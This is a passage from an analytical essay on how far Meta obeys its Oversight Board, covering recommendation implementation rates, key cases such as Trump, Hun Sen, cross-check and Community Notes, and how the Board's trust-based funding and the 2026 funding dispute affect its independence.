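
McConnell's criticism is evidence against the view that Meta controls the Board, but it came after Meta had made the decision. Meta has since promised funding through 2028, which counts against a simple prediction that it would withdraw its support. It could still do so less visibly, by funding the Board but no longer consulting it on major changes. The cases and policy questions that Meta sends to the Board are therefore a better guide to its support than the budget alone.

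Douek's account implies, by contrast, that the Board would keep rebuking Meta for poor procedure while leaving the most divisive choices to the company and counting reforms without measuring their effects. Harsh language, such as that in its 2026 decision on Meta's deepfake rules, is therefore not evidence against her. Better evidence against her would be a definite answer to a question that divides the public, with reasons that moderators could apply to the next case and a later report on what happened to users. Her account should also apply outside Meta. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for removals, hear appeals and let users take disputes to outside bodies. If she is right, those bodies will also be tempted to favour form over results.

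## Whether Meta does what the Board says

Defenders and critics of the Oversight Board both expect Meta to obey it when doing so requires little sacrifice, so we can learn little from a compliance rate unless we also know what Meta sacrificed to comply. Meta does not publish this information, so outsiders have to infer it from what the Board asked for, whether Meta had already resisted it, and who might have punished the company for agreeing.

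### Rulings on posts

The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions, and one of its members says Meta has carried out all of them. The Board also wrote in its five-year report that Meta had kept its promise to honour rulings on individual posts. The Board has an interest in looking powerful, but this claim is easy to check. A user who wins an appeal can see whether Meta has restored the post, and would have good reason to complain if it had not.

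Many of the rulings required nothing of Meta. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), 31 of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024 were summary decisions, issued after Meta had already reversed itself. The Board could have forced Meta to do something it still opposed only in the other 34, and only when the Board disagreed with Meta.

Even a contested ruling usually concerns only a post or two. People submitted 558,235 cases to the Board in 2024, or about 8,600 for every decision it issued. Meta can restore a satirical picture with almost no effort and without changing the system that removed it.

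### What the 75 percent figure counts

Recommendations can require much more of Meta, because they ask it to change rules or systems that affect everyone. In its five-year report, the Board said Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. In its annual report, the Board gave almost the same figure, 74% of 317, but described it as including recommendations Meta had not implemented, either because it was still working on them or because it said it already did what they asked.

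The annual report also breaks down the total as of 18 August 2025. The percentages here are shares of all 317 recommendations, and the last column gives their running total, from the strictest definition of success to the loosest.

| Status according to the Board | Number | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information shows Meta did it | 60 | 19% | 19% |
| Published information shows Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% | 34% |
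| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% | 62% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% | 77% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% | |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% | |
| Meta left it out or answered a different request | 26 | 8% | |

Under a strict definition, Meta has followed 19% of the Board's recommendations. Counting partial changes raises the rate to 34%. The rate reaches the Board's figure of 74% only if unfinished work and changes that Meta has not proved it made are also counted, which brings the total to 77%. The Board does not explain the difference. Meta turned down, ignored or rewrote the other 72 recommendations, or 23%.

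The homepage of the Oversight Board (2024) gave another figure, 60% "implemented or in progress". This matches the Board's December 2023 tally, excluding the changes Meta had not proved. By the same definition, the rate was 62% in August 2025, so most of the apparent rise from 60% to 75% comes from counting an extra category.

The strict rate is too harsh in some ways. The Board first asked Meta to align its rules for Facebook and Instagram in January 2021. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 commentary by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on how the Board checks Meta's work, reports that Meta had not done so by December 2023. The Board now lists the unified rules among the changes Meta made in 2024 and early 2025. A strict count would have treated this change as a failure for about three years, even though Meta was slowly making it.

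A fairer calculation leaves out recommendations still in progress. By August 2025, Meta had finished with 226 recommendations, whether or not it had implemented them. The Board could confirm from published information that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 of these, or 47%, up from 41% in December 2023.

Meta may also have made some of the changes that the Board has not confirmed. Shiffman and colleagues explain that the Board can easily confirm a change to Meta's published rules, but needs internal data to confirm a change in how moderators or software apply them. Meta often hesitates to share such data on privacy or security grounds, and sometimes does not collect it. In 2023, changes to written rules made up 51% of the recommendations that the Board had confirmed, while changes to enforcement made up 47% of those in progress. An older Oversight Board table shows the same pattern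 in a case about breast cancer photographs. Meta had clarified its written nudity rule, but had only reported progress on publishing how often human reviewers reversed automated removals.

"Work Meta already does" is the most doubtful category. In 2026, for example, the Board recommended that Meta stop relying on signals from outside partners to find dangerous misinformation during a crisis, and use its own experts to look for it instead. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table of the company's replies, lists this as something Meta already does. The Board presumably thought otherwise. Either the Board misunderstood Meta's systems or Meta described them too favorably, and outsiders cannot tell which.

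Meta can also respond to a different request from the one the Board made. In 2021 the Board asked for a report on how Facebook had enforced all of its rules during the pandemic, but Facebook replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues blame this partly on the Board, which had combined several requests in one recommendation and communicated with Facebook only in writing. The two sides cleared the matter up in conversation, and the Board now says in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

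Meta's own count is looser than the Board's. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations, which includes ideas it might yet reject. In the 43 most recent replies in its table on 5 June 2026, going back to June 2025, Meta promised to implement 6 recommendations in full and 13 in part, was still assessing 18, said it already did 5 and refused 1. Meta's measure would count the first three groups, 37 of the 43 recommendations, yet Meta had not marked any of them complete.

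Meta does finish some older recommendations. The appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 covers 89 that were still active. Of these, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term.

All these figures come from the Board or Meta, not an outside auditor. The Board's tally is the better of the two because the Board asks for proof that Meta has acted, though in its first year it recorded only whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. In July 2021 it set up a committee to track what Meta did next, and by the third quarter of 2022 it could confirm that Meta had fully or partly implemented 27% of the Board's recommendations, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter than in the second*.

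A percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight, so a clearer sentence in the rulebook counts as much as a reform that angers a government. Seeing how Meta behaves when the stakes are high requires looking at particular cases.

### Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him but rejected the indefinite penalty, which was not in the company's policies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarised the ruling as giving Facebook six months to choose between a time limit and a permanent ban, in line with its standard penalties.

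Facebook responded within about a month by publishing a new scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. It gave Trump the longest suspension on that scale, two years from January 2021. Meta restored his accounts in early 2023.

Facebook complied with the ruling on Trump's suspension, but the Board had left it to decide the disputed question of how long the suspension should last. A short suspension, a long one or a permanent ban could each have satisfied the ruling, so Facebook could choose whichever suited it best. It also answered the objection that it had no rule for the penalty by writing one afterwards. The new rule helped politicians in later cases more than it helped Trump, who could not have known the penalty in advance.

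The Board's ruling on Donald Trump's suspension placed a modest constraint on Facebook, mostly on its procedures. The company could no longer keep him off the platform while it waited to see how American politics turned out, and it had to give a date and a reason. The Board also asked for a public policy on crises, which Meta created in August 2022.

### Hun Sen's video and his accounts

A harder test was a video that Cambodia's Hun Sen streamed on Facebook in January 2023, in which he threatened his opponents. Meta judged that the video broke its rules but left it up as newsworthy. In June the Board overruled Meta, and the company took the video down.

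Yoshino's fear that Hun Sen would expel Facebook proved wrong, but Meta could not have known that when it obeyed the Board. Meta had also considered the video carefully and reached the opposite conclusion from the Board's, so it was not simply correcting a careless mistake. Of the Board's rulings on posts, this one is the best evidence that Meta's promise to obey can change what it does.

The Board also recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta refused, saying its rules did not provide for such a suspension.

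The Hun Sen case cannot show whether Meta deleted the video but refused to suspend his account because it had promised to obey only the first kind of decision. Suspending a head of government for half a year would also have been far more provocative than deleting one video, and Meta may have refused for that reason. The Board could remove the threat Hun Sen had already made, which people had been able to watch for months, but it could not stop him from using the same account to make another.

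### Cross-check

While considering Trump's suspension, the Board asked Facebook about cross-check, its programme of extra review for prominent users. Facebook said the programme affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, showing that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Both statements could be true, since a long list of users might produce few decisions, but the Board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook then asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on the programme.

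The opinion came out in December 2022. The Board wanted Meta to be "radically" more transparent about cross-check and to put more resources into it, Robertson (2022) reported in The Verge. The Board objected that Meta did not make clear which accounts had this protection, and that some posts stayed online although they broke the rules. People could keep viewing and sharing a post while it waited for extra review. If the post was a credible threat or an intimate picture published without consent, most of the damage might be done before anyone reached a decision.

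The Board made 32 recommendations, and in March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part. It changed how it drew up, checked and monitored the list of protected users. It also worked through a backlog that had left some posts online for weeks or months. Meta told the Board that for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolution was 96% shorter than in the previous half-year.

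These are substantial improvements, even though the figures come from Meta and the comparison starts from a bad period. They required money and staff, and they removed some of famous users' protection. They are probably the best example of an adopted recommendation constraining Meta. But although Meta fixed the delays, it refused to mark publicly which accounts were on the list, which was one of the Board's main demands. Outsiders therefore still could not check whether it was favouring its business partners or political friends.

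The Board was already asking Meta about cross-check before Haugen's documents leaked, but Meta's answer gave little idea of the programme's size. The Board examined cross-check closely only after a newspaper had the evidence. It then found out a good deal that the newspaper had not, so its power to question Meta is useful, but perhaps most useful when Meta knows that somebody else already has the documents.

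### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check facts in the United States. It also loosened its rules on hate speech. It replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, in which users write short corrections to other people's posts. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

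Meta did not consult the Board about the change, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The charter did not require it to, since only Meta can request a policy advisory opinion. But this was the largest change to Meta's moderation since the Board began work, and it concerned the subject Meta had created the Board to consider, so a company that valued the Board's judgement on hard questions had an obvious reason to ask.

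The Board had to wait for individual cases, and issued its first decisions under the new rules in April 2025. A majority agreed with Meta that two videos attacking transgender people's access to women's toilets and sports could stay up. In another case, the Board ordered Meta to remove posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain. It also criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. The Board urged the company to examine whether the changes could have "uneven consequences globally", especially in countries in crisis, and to report every six months on how well Community Notes worked, according to InnovationAus.

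The Board asked Meta to find out how its new hate speech rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, including minors, and people in poorer regions of the world, to reduce those risks, and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from the rules. Meta replied on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of all these requests. Meta's table still showed the same answer on 5 June 2026.

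Meta could reasonably take a year to plan a study of harm across many countries, but not to delete a word. It presumably had political reasons to hesitate, because removing the word would have reopened a quarrel with the American conservatives who liked the new rules. It avoided that quarrel without having to refuse the Board. In its statistics, Meta still counts these requests among the 80% that it is implementing or exploring.

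The episode fits the critics' predictions better than anything else in the record. Meta acted first on a decision that mattered to its relations with the US government, left the Board to rule on a few of the resulting posts, and postponed its answer to the broader objections. It did carry out the binding rulings, so it broke no formal promise.

### Community Notes abroad

Later in 2025 Meta did ask the Board for advice on what should lead it to leave a country out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board accepted the request on 19 November. Meta did not ask whether notes worked or whether they were better than fact-checking, and according to Engadget it "respectfully" asked the Board to avoid general criticism of the system.

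The Oversight Board published *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* in March 2026. Meta had given the Board some general figures in confidence, such as the number of contributors and the average time they took to agree, but not the full records of notes and ratings. The Board therefore could not evaluate how the system had performed in America, and relied on research into the similar system on X.

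The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised leaving out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments, a history of organised disinformation or persistent obstacles to internet access. Its reasons follow from how the algorithm works. If a government can identify contributors, critics will be afraid to take part. A government that controls thousands of accounts can make them appear to disagree for months and then use them all to support a false note. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, an algorithm that checks for agreement across only one divide may publish a note that two majority groups like and a minority finds dangerous.

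The Board's one request that it could check was that Meta give it, every six months during the initial expansion, the criteria for choosing countries and evidence of how it had applied them. Meta answered on 5 June, in its *Community Notes PAO*, that it would implement this "in part". It intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider" and to discuss the format later. It named no country that it would leave out. By the dates on Meta's page, the reply took 71 days, although Meta had promised one within 60.

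In September Meta announced a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Oversight Board (2026) said in a statement on 10 September that some of its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of those countries. It said it had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria, and repeated that Meta should publish data on the American programme before expanding elsewhere.

The Board's co-chairs acknowledged that Meta was following their advice to test carefully before a full launch. Meta could also argue that the first six-monthly report was not yet due, because the expansion had barely started. But the report was supposed to show how Meta chose its countries, and Meta had now chosen 16 without showing the Board how it chose them.

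Fact-checking outside the United States was also at risk. Meta had told the Board that Community Notes and fact-checks served different purposes, but Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company was now suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta wanted notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. The Board urged Meta not to replace fact-checking with notes, partly because people who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

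The few figures Meta released do little to answer the question. Meta said that more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about one published note for every 28 people who signed up. Many of them may have written notes that never won enough agreement to be published. The figures don't show whether the notes were accurate, or whether they appeared before most people had seen the false post.

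So far, the March opinion may have made Meta more cautious about how it tests, but there is no public sign that it has changed where the company tests. An article in Just Security treats the opinion as evidence that the Board can meaningfully check a platform's power. That would be right if Meta used the Board's criteria to rule out countries.

### Bans, deepfakes and elections

The Board made progress on banned accounts in 2026. Users had long complained that Meta could delete years of their photographs and contacts with little explanation, but the Board had been able to review only posts. On 4 June it issued its first ruling on a permanent ban. According to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026), the Board laid down principles for Meta and rival platforms to follow, including clear information and a fair appeals process.

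The ruling itself required little of Meta. Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures in Meta's Account Rules* reports that the Board upheld the ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted visual threats against a female journalist, and blamed Meta for removing the threats late. Following the recommendations would require more. Meta uses one system that adds up strikes for minor violations and another that bans people at once for serious ones. The Board found that Meta explained the difference badly and asked for a page where users could see their violations and penalties, as LatestLY reported.

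The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case on 2 December. Meta had banned an Instagram account in February because its name contained a racial slur and its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement of the early twentieth century. The account had no other content. Meta wants advice on when a name or a picture is enough to justify a ban.

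The case raises a sensible question but poses little risk to Meta. Meta itself referred the case to the Board, although the announcement is headed "User Appeal", and the account's owner never appealed to Meta. If the Board overturns the ban, Meta will have to restore an empty account that its owner has not asked for. A better test of compliance would be a ruling that made Meta restore a popular account whose return would anger a government, or pay for human review of every permanent ban.

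Meta and the Board disagree more sharply about deepfakes. In May 2026 Meta refused the Board's request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated material, the only outright refusal among its 43 latest replies. On 17 September the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes from Facebook, one of a Scottish councillor and the other of a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). The Board can order Meta to remove individual videos, but it cannot make the company write rules that would cover other deepfakes.

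After mistakes in Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring how well it protected elections, and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta told the Board that it had adopted the recommendation and created a framework with eight parts. The Board welcomed this in its five-year report but said it had not yet seen the framework in use.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about two new failures by Meta. The company had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Trump, shortly before the midterm elections. It had also wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed the No Kings removal on technical glitches, according to Combs (2026). The Board said Meta still had no public measures of whether its election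 work succeeded, and instead cited totals such as the number of accounts removed.

The co-chairs also found it unclear why cross-check had not covered No Kings, since the programme lets Meta designate important civic groups for human review. The Board had asked Meta four years earlier to say who was on the list. Because the co-chairs were issuing a statement and not ruling on a case, Meta did not have to act on it or even reply within 60 days.

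In 2026 Meta announced that it would rely more on advanced AI models to moderate posts. Within days the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale, But Is Not Without Risk*. They saw benefits, such as better moderation in languages that Meta had neglected, but asked Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the new systems independently. The offer suggests that Meta had not yet given the Board this job.

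### What Meta would have done anyway

In contested rulings on posts, Meta's earlier decision is a good guide to what would have happened without the Board. Before the Board ruled on Hun Sen's video, for example, Meta had reviewed it and decided to leave it up. Without the ruling, the video would probably have stayed up, though a public outcry might have changed Meta's mind later. This partly answers the usual objection to all such evidence, which is that nobody can see how Meta would have behaved without the Board.

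Recommendations are much harder to judge. One of the Board's favourite examples is its advice that Meta stop automatically removing posts that applied the word "shaheed", or "martyr", to people on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. After Meta changed the rule, the Board's data team compared popular posts from March to August 2024 with those from October 2024 to April 2025, and found that the later period had 19.5% more posts a day containing the word.

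The new rule may well have caused the increase, but other things changed too. In September and October 2024 Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas, which would have led many people to write about martyrs under any rule. In January 2025 Meta loosened its moderation generally. The Board could have checked whether other words common in posts about the war had become more frequent along with "shaheed". Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that to credit any one recommendation with a change in Meta's statistics, the Board would have to rule out other causes that it cannot observe.

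Even a perfect measurement of a rule's effect would not show whether Meta would have changed the rule without the Board. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated posts in May 2024 after the Board recommended it, and in 29 days that October users viewed labelled posts more than 360 million times on Facebook and 330 million times on Instagram. But Meta had other reasons to act, because 2024 had major elections and widespread alarm about deepfakes. Meta might have introduced the labels anyway, and the Board may only have decided their form or brought them forward by a few months.

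Some successful recommendations also suited Meta. At the Board's suggestion, Meta now lets first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson about the rule they broke. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80% of them finished it. The lesson is kinder to users than a penalty and keeps them posting, so Meta had little reason to resist it. The Board deserves credit for good ideas in such cases, but it isn't constraining the company.

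The adoption rate could overstate or understate the Board's influence for two further reasons. The Board may avoid asking for things it expects Meta to refuse. A board that makes ten small requests and wins eight will have a higher adoption rate than one that makes ten large requests and wins three, even if the second achieves more. Meta may also fix problems before the Board can take them up, and no tracker records the mistakes it avoids this way.

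These difficulties matter less when comparing Meta's responses with one another, since the same company was answering the same Board throughout. Meta has taken down a prime minister's video at some risk to its business in his country, and has spent money to make cross-check faster and fairer. It has been much less willing to suspend a ruler's account, reveal whom it protects or revisit rules that pleased the American government. The Board's rulings on posts are binding, but the other advice Meta has accepted is mostly about how to carry out its policies, and the company still decides for itself which powerful people to offend.

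## Whether the company can end or starve the body it funds

The Oversight Board relies on Meta for its income, even when it criticises the company over cross-check or Community Notes. Meta cannot reclaim what it has already paid into the Board's trust, but it can pay less, stop paying, or send the Board less work. In 2026, journalists reported that the company was doing or considering all three.

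### What Meta has paid

Facebook first committed $130 million in December 2019. Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* reported that the company expected the money to cover offices, staff and travel for at least six years, or two full terms. In July 2022 Meta promised another $150 million, which the Oversight Board said was in addition to the original sum, for a total of $280 million. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, welcomed the payment as "a vote of confidence in the work of the Board", but Meta could also decline to make such payments.

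Sources disagree about how much Meta committed in 2024. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) cites a blog post by the Board for a commitment of at least $30 million a year over three years, or $90 million. In the Oversight Board's annual report, however, Neal describes a single contribution of $30 million that topped up the trust and secured the Board's operations through 2027. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* also treats the $30 million as a total. The accounts could both be true if the trust still had about $60 million, because another $30 million would then have covered three years at $30 million a year, but this is a guess. Neal's figure is safer to use in a total because his trust received the money.

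| Announced | Sum | Meant to last | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | At least six years | None |
| July 2022 | $150 million | No end date given | None, as it came on top of the first sum |
| 2024 | $30 million, or $30 million a year for three years | Through 2027 | The larger figure may include money already in the trust |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 | May include money Meta had already promised for 2028 |

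Meta's commitments total $323 million using Neal's figure, or $383 million using the larger one. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported in April 2026 that the Board had received more than $280 million. This is closer to the lower total, but Engadget may have just added the first two sums.

### What a year costs

Facebook's original estimate implied a budget of about $22 million a year. At that rate, $280 million would have lasted until late 2032, but the trust needed more money in 2024 to reach the end of 2027. Spread over 2020 through 2027, the first three payments average about $39 million a year, before any investment income. The trust also set up Appeals Centre Europe, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*, so the Board did not spend all of this itself. The $30 million a year that Reuters reported is therefore a reasonable, slightly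 cautious estimate of what the Board costs.

The table below divides $30 million by several measures of the Board's work in 2024. Each row assigns the whole budget to one kind of work, so the rows can't be added together.

| Measure | Number in 2024 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All case decisions, by the Board's count | 65 | $462,000 |
| All case decisions, by Meta's count | 53 | $566,000 |
| Decisions excluding summary ones | 34 | $882,000 |
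| Recommendations | 48 | $625,000 |
| Cases submitted | 558,235 | $54 |

The two counts of decisions differ because the Board lists 31 summary decisions and Meta lists 19. By either count, half a million dollars is a lot to spend on deciding whether a post should stay up, though it is easier to justify if the decision leads to a better rule for billions of users.

For Meta, $30 million is a tiny amount, 0.018% of its 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion. Some critics want the company to spend far more. AFP's *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* quotes Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, as saying that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster".

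### Why the protection wears off

Yoshino and Lemos define an oversight body as financially independent if the company cannot control its decisions by clawing back funding or penalising members. The Board's trust meets that definition, but it protects the Board less as the money runs down.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose an oversight body needs $30 million at the end of each year and its investments earn 4% a year after inflation. If *B* is the annual budget, *r* the return and *n* the number of years, a fund that will be empty after *n* years must start with

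*B* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

That is $157 million for six years. To pay the same budget indefinitely from its returns alone, an endowment needs *B* / *r*, or $750 million.

| Start of year | Six-year fund | Years of budget left | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $157 million | 6 | $750 million |
| 3 | $109 million | 4 | $750 million |
| 5 | $57 million | 2 | $750 million |
| 6 | $29 million | 1 | $750 million |
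| 7 | $0 | 0 | $750 million |

If the body expected a ruling to make the company refuse to renew its funding, it could issue that ruling in year 1 and still operate for six years, by which time the company's managers might have changed or forgotten the quarrel. In year 6, the same ruling would put the staff out of work within twelve months. If the body had an endowment, the company's refusal would make no difference in either year.

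The Board has moved down this table. It began with money expected to last six years. The 2024 top-up funded it through 2027, and the May 2026 payment added only one year, through 2028. By December 2026 it had about two years of funding left, about as much as the six-year fund has at the start of year 5.

Meta could have afforded the endowment, since $750 million was about 40 hours of its 2024 revenue. The $280 million it had promised by 2022 could also have funded a smaller permanent board. Invested on the same terms, it would have produced about $11 million a year, a little over a third of the Board's budget. The smaller board would have decided fewer cases and probably hired fewer researchers, but it would never have had to ask Meta to renew its funding.

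One reasonable objection to a permanent endowment is that a body that cannot run out of money can become slow or irrelevant, and no one can close it. Another is that a company has some right to ask whether an experiment is working before it pays for more. An endowment also would not make Meta accept more recommendations. But if Meta can choose whether to renew the funding, it can end it because the board works badly or because the board holds Meta to account more effectively than Meta would like.

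### The funding dispute of 2026

The Board had already laid off staff in 2024, in what Neal called "targeted cuts". Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers* quotes him as "fully confident" that Meta would provide more money, which it did that year.

Engadget reported that the Board began talks with Meta in autumn 2025 about working for other companies. That December, Carozza told Engadget that there had been "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies, which he would not name. In the report it published on 19 March 2026, Meta called the Board an "industry-leading model" and said that regulators and other platforms were increasingly looking to it.

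Two weeks later, at the start of April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gave a very different picture. Its sources said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop funding it altogether after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The two sides were negotiating a compromise, and one option was for the trust to create a new organisation to do similar work for other platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* quotes Platformer as saying that ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option".

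The Board's trust is irrevocable, but it cannot protect money that Meta has not yet paid into it, so Meta could still cut the Board's funding. Engadget reported in mid-April that Meta was paying in instalments and had handed over only half of the 2028 instalment, which was already smaller than earlier ones. A Meta spokesperson pointed to earlier reports that the company had committed to fund the Board through 2028 and said that "nothing has changed".

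Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Fewer case referrals would hardly reduce the Board's caseload, since Meta submitted only 8 of the cases in 2024 and users submitted the rest. The policy questions matter more, because the Board can issue a policy advisory opinion only if Meta asks for one. It published just one in 2024. By asking less often, Meta can keep the Board away from its biggest decisions without changing the Board's funding.

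On 28 May the Board announced the additional money meant to keep it running through 2028. Carozza wrote that Meta would also keep requesting policy opinions. He did not mention the amount, the expected layoffs or any funding after 2028. The amount was $13 million, according to heise online and other outlets. Techyes cautioned in *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) that the payment did not necessarily change Meta's plans to stop funding the Board after 2028.

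It is unclear how much of the $13 million Meta provided in May was new, because Meta had already claimed in April to be funding the Board through 2028. If the money was the unpaid half of the 2028 instalment, the full instalment was $26 million, a little below the $30 million a year reported for 2024. In that case Meta had paid late what it had already promised, and the Board had presented the payment as a gift. If the money was extra, Meta had partly reversed its cuts. Either way, the trust now held the money and Meta could no longer withhold it.

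### Why Meta has not let the Board work for others

Another paying company would reduce the Board's dependence on Meta. Meta has long encouraged the Board to look for other funding, and its executives once promoted the idea that the Board could serve other social media platforms. According to Engadget's source, some AI companies had privately indicated they were open to working with the Board, though none had publicly shown interest.

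The Board's plan needs changes to its governing documents, which Meta would have to approve. Meta readily agreed to such changes when the trust wanted to fund the European appeals body. This time, months after the talks began, Meta's officials had not said whether they would agree, and Engadget reported that top executives would probably have to give the approval.

Meta has a fair reason to hesitate. For five years its staff have briefed Board members on how its moderation systems work, including details that are not public. Meta now competes with AI companies, some of which could become the Board's clients. A law firm with two rival clients would assign separate teams and bar them from sharing information. The Board might do the same, but this would be harder because its whole membership reviews every draft decision.

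The Board is still in a bad position because Meta can reduce its payments while withholding the consent the Board needs to earn money elsewhere. In his May announcement, Carozza promised only to share the Board's lessons with AI developers, which would not require any change to its documents. Tolomia (2026) still described the question of outside work as open in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

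### Three bodies without a trust

Google, Twitter and Axon also set up outside groups to advise them, but none of the three had an irrevocable fund.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on the ethics of AI. Its members included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google abandoned the council on 4 April, before it had met.

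Twitter's Trust and Safety Council lasted from 2016 to December 2022. By the end, about 100 members, many of them campaign groups and charities, advised the company on problems such as harassment and child abuse. Three members resigned soon after Elon Musk bought the company, saying that users were becoming less safe. A few days later, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet Twitter staff, the company emailed them to say it was dissolving the council.

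Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. At first the company took some of the board's advice, including a 2019 recommendation not to put face recognition on its cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

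The trust gave the Oversight Board time that these groups did not have. Meta could not have closed it in nine days or by email. When the Board criticised the January 2025 policy changes that April, its members kept their posts and its staff had the money to keep working. The trust would also protect the Board if someone with no interest in it took charge of Meta, which is roughly what happened to Twitter's council when Musk arrived. That protection would last only as long as the money, but in two or three years the Board could publish a good deal that Meta would rather it did not.

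The trust did not give the Oversight Board a say in important decisions. Axon went ahead with its drones after hearing its board's objections, and Meta made its 2025 policy changes without asking its Board. Axon's board members, who had no trust to protect them, got a more dramatic result, because the company paused the drones as they left. Oversight Board members stayed when campaigners urged them to resign in 2025, and Meta kept its new policies.

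Resigning might not have worked on Meta. Axon's drones were only a plan and were easy to pause, whereas reversing the changes at Meta would have angered the US government. The Axon members could also resign only once. Still, members of a body with secure funding give up more when they leave, including the chance to use the remaining money, so a trust may make them less willing to resign, which is one of the few threats they have.

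### Punishment, economy or lost interest

Meta may have acted as it did in 2026 to punish the Board for its criticism, to save money, or because it had lost interest.

The timing gives the punishment theory some support. Tolomia mentioned the funding news alongside the Board's "sharp public criticism" of Meta in April 2025, and the cuts came the following year. According to the Platformer report quoted by Tech Brew, nobody knew what changes the Board would have to make to secure more money. This is also worrying, because a recipient asked for unspecified changes may well conclude that softer criticism is one of them.

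But Meta's later behaviour does not look much like retaliation. The Board published its critical opinion on Community Notes in late March 2026, and Meta gave it more money two months later. Engadget's source attributed Meta's reluctance about outside work to competition and confidential information, not to anger about a ruling. Meta was still referring cases to the Board in December 2026, including the one about the banned Instagram account.

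The Oversight Board also continued to criticise Meta after the payment, over deepfakes, Community Notes and elections in September and October. If Meta hoped to intimidate the Board, it had not succeeded by then. But the Board had another reason to sound independent, since it was looking for a wider role. On 1 October it published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to people building AI, who would have little use for an overseer known to be timid.

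There is better evidence that Meta wanted to save money. Platformer linked the Board's budget cuts to the cost of AI infrastructure. Meta was also cutting staff, and IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026) put that year's job losses at 8,000. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60% before it cancelled a second wave of layoffs. Meta could have reduced the Board's budget as part of these wider cuts, without any grudge against the Board.

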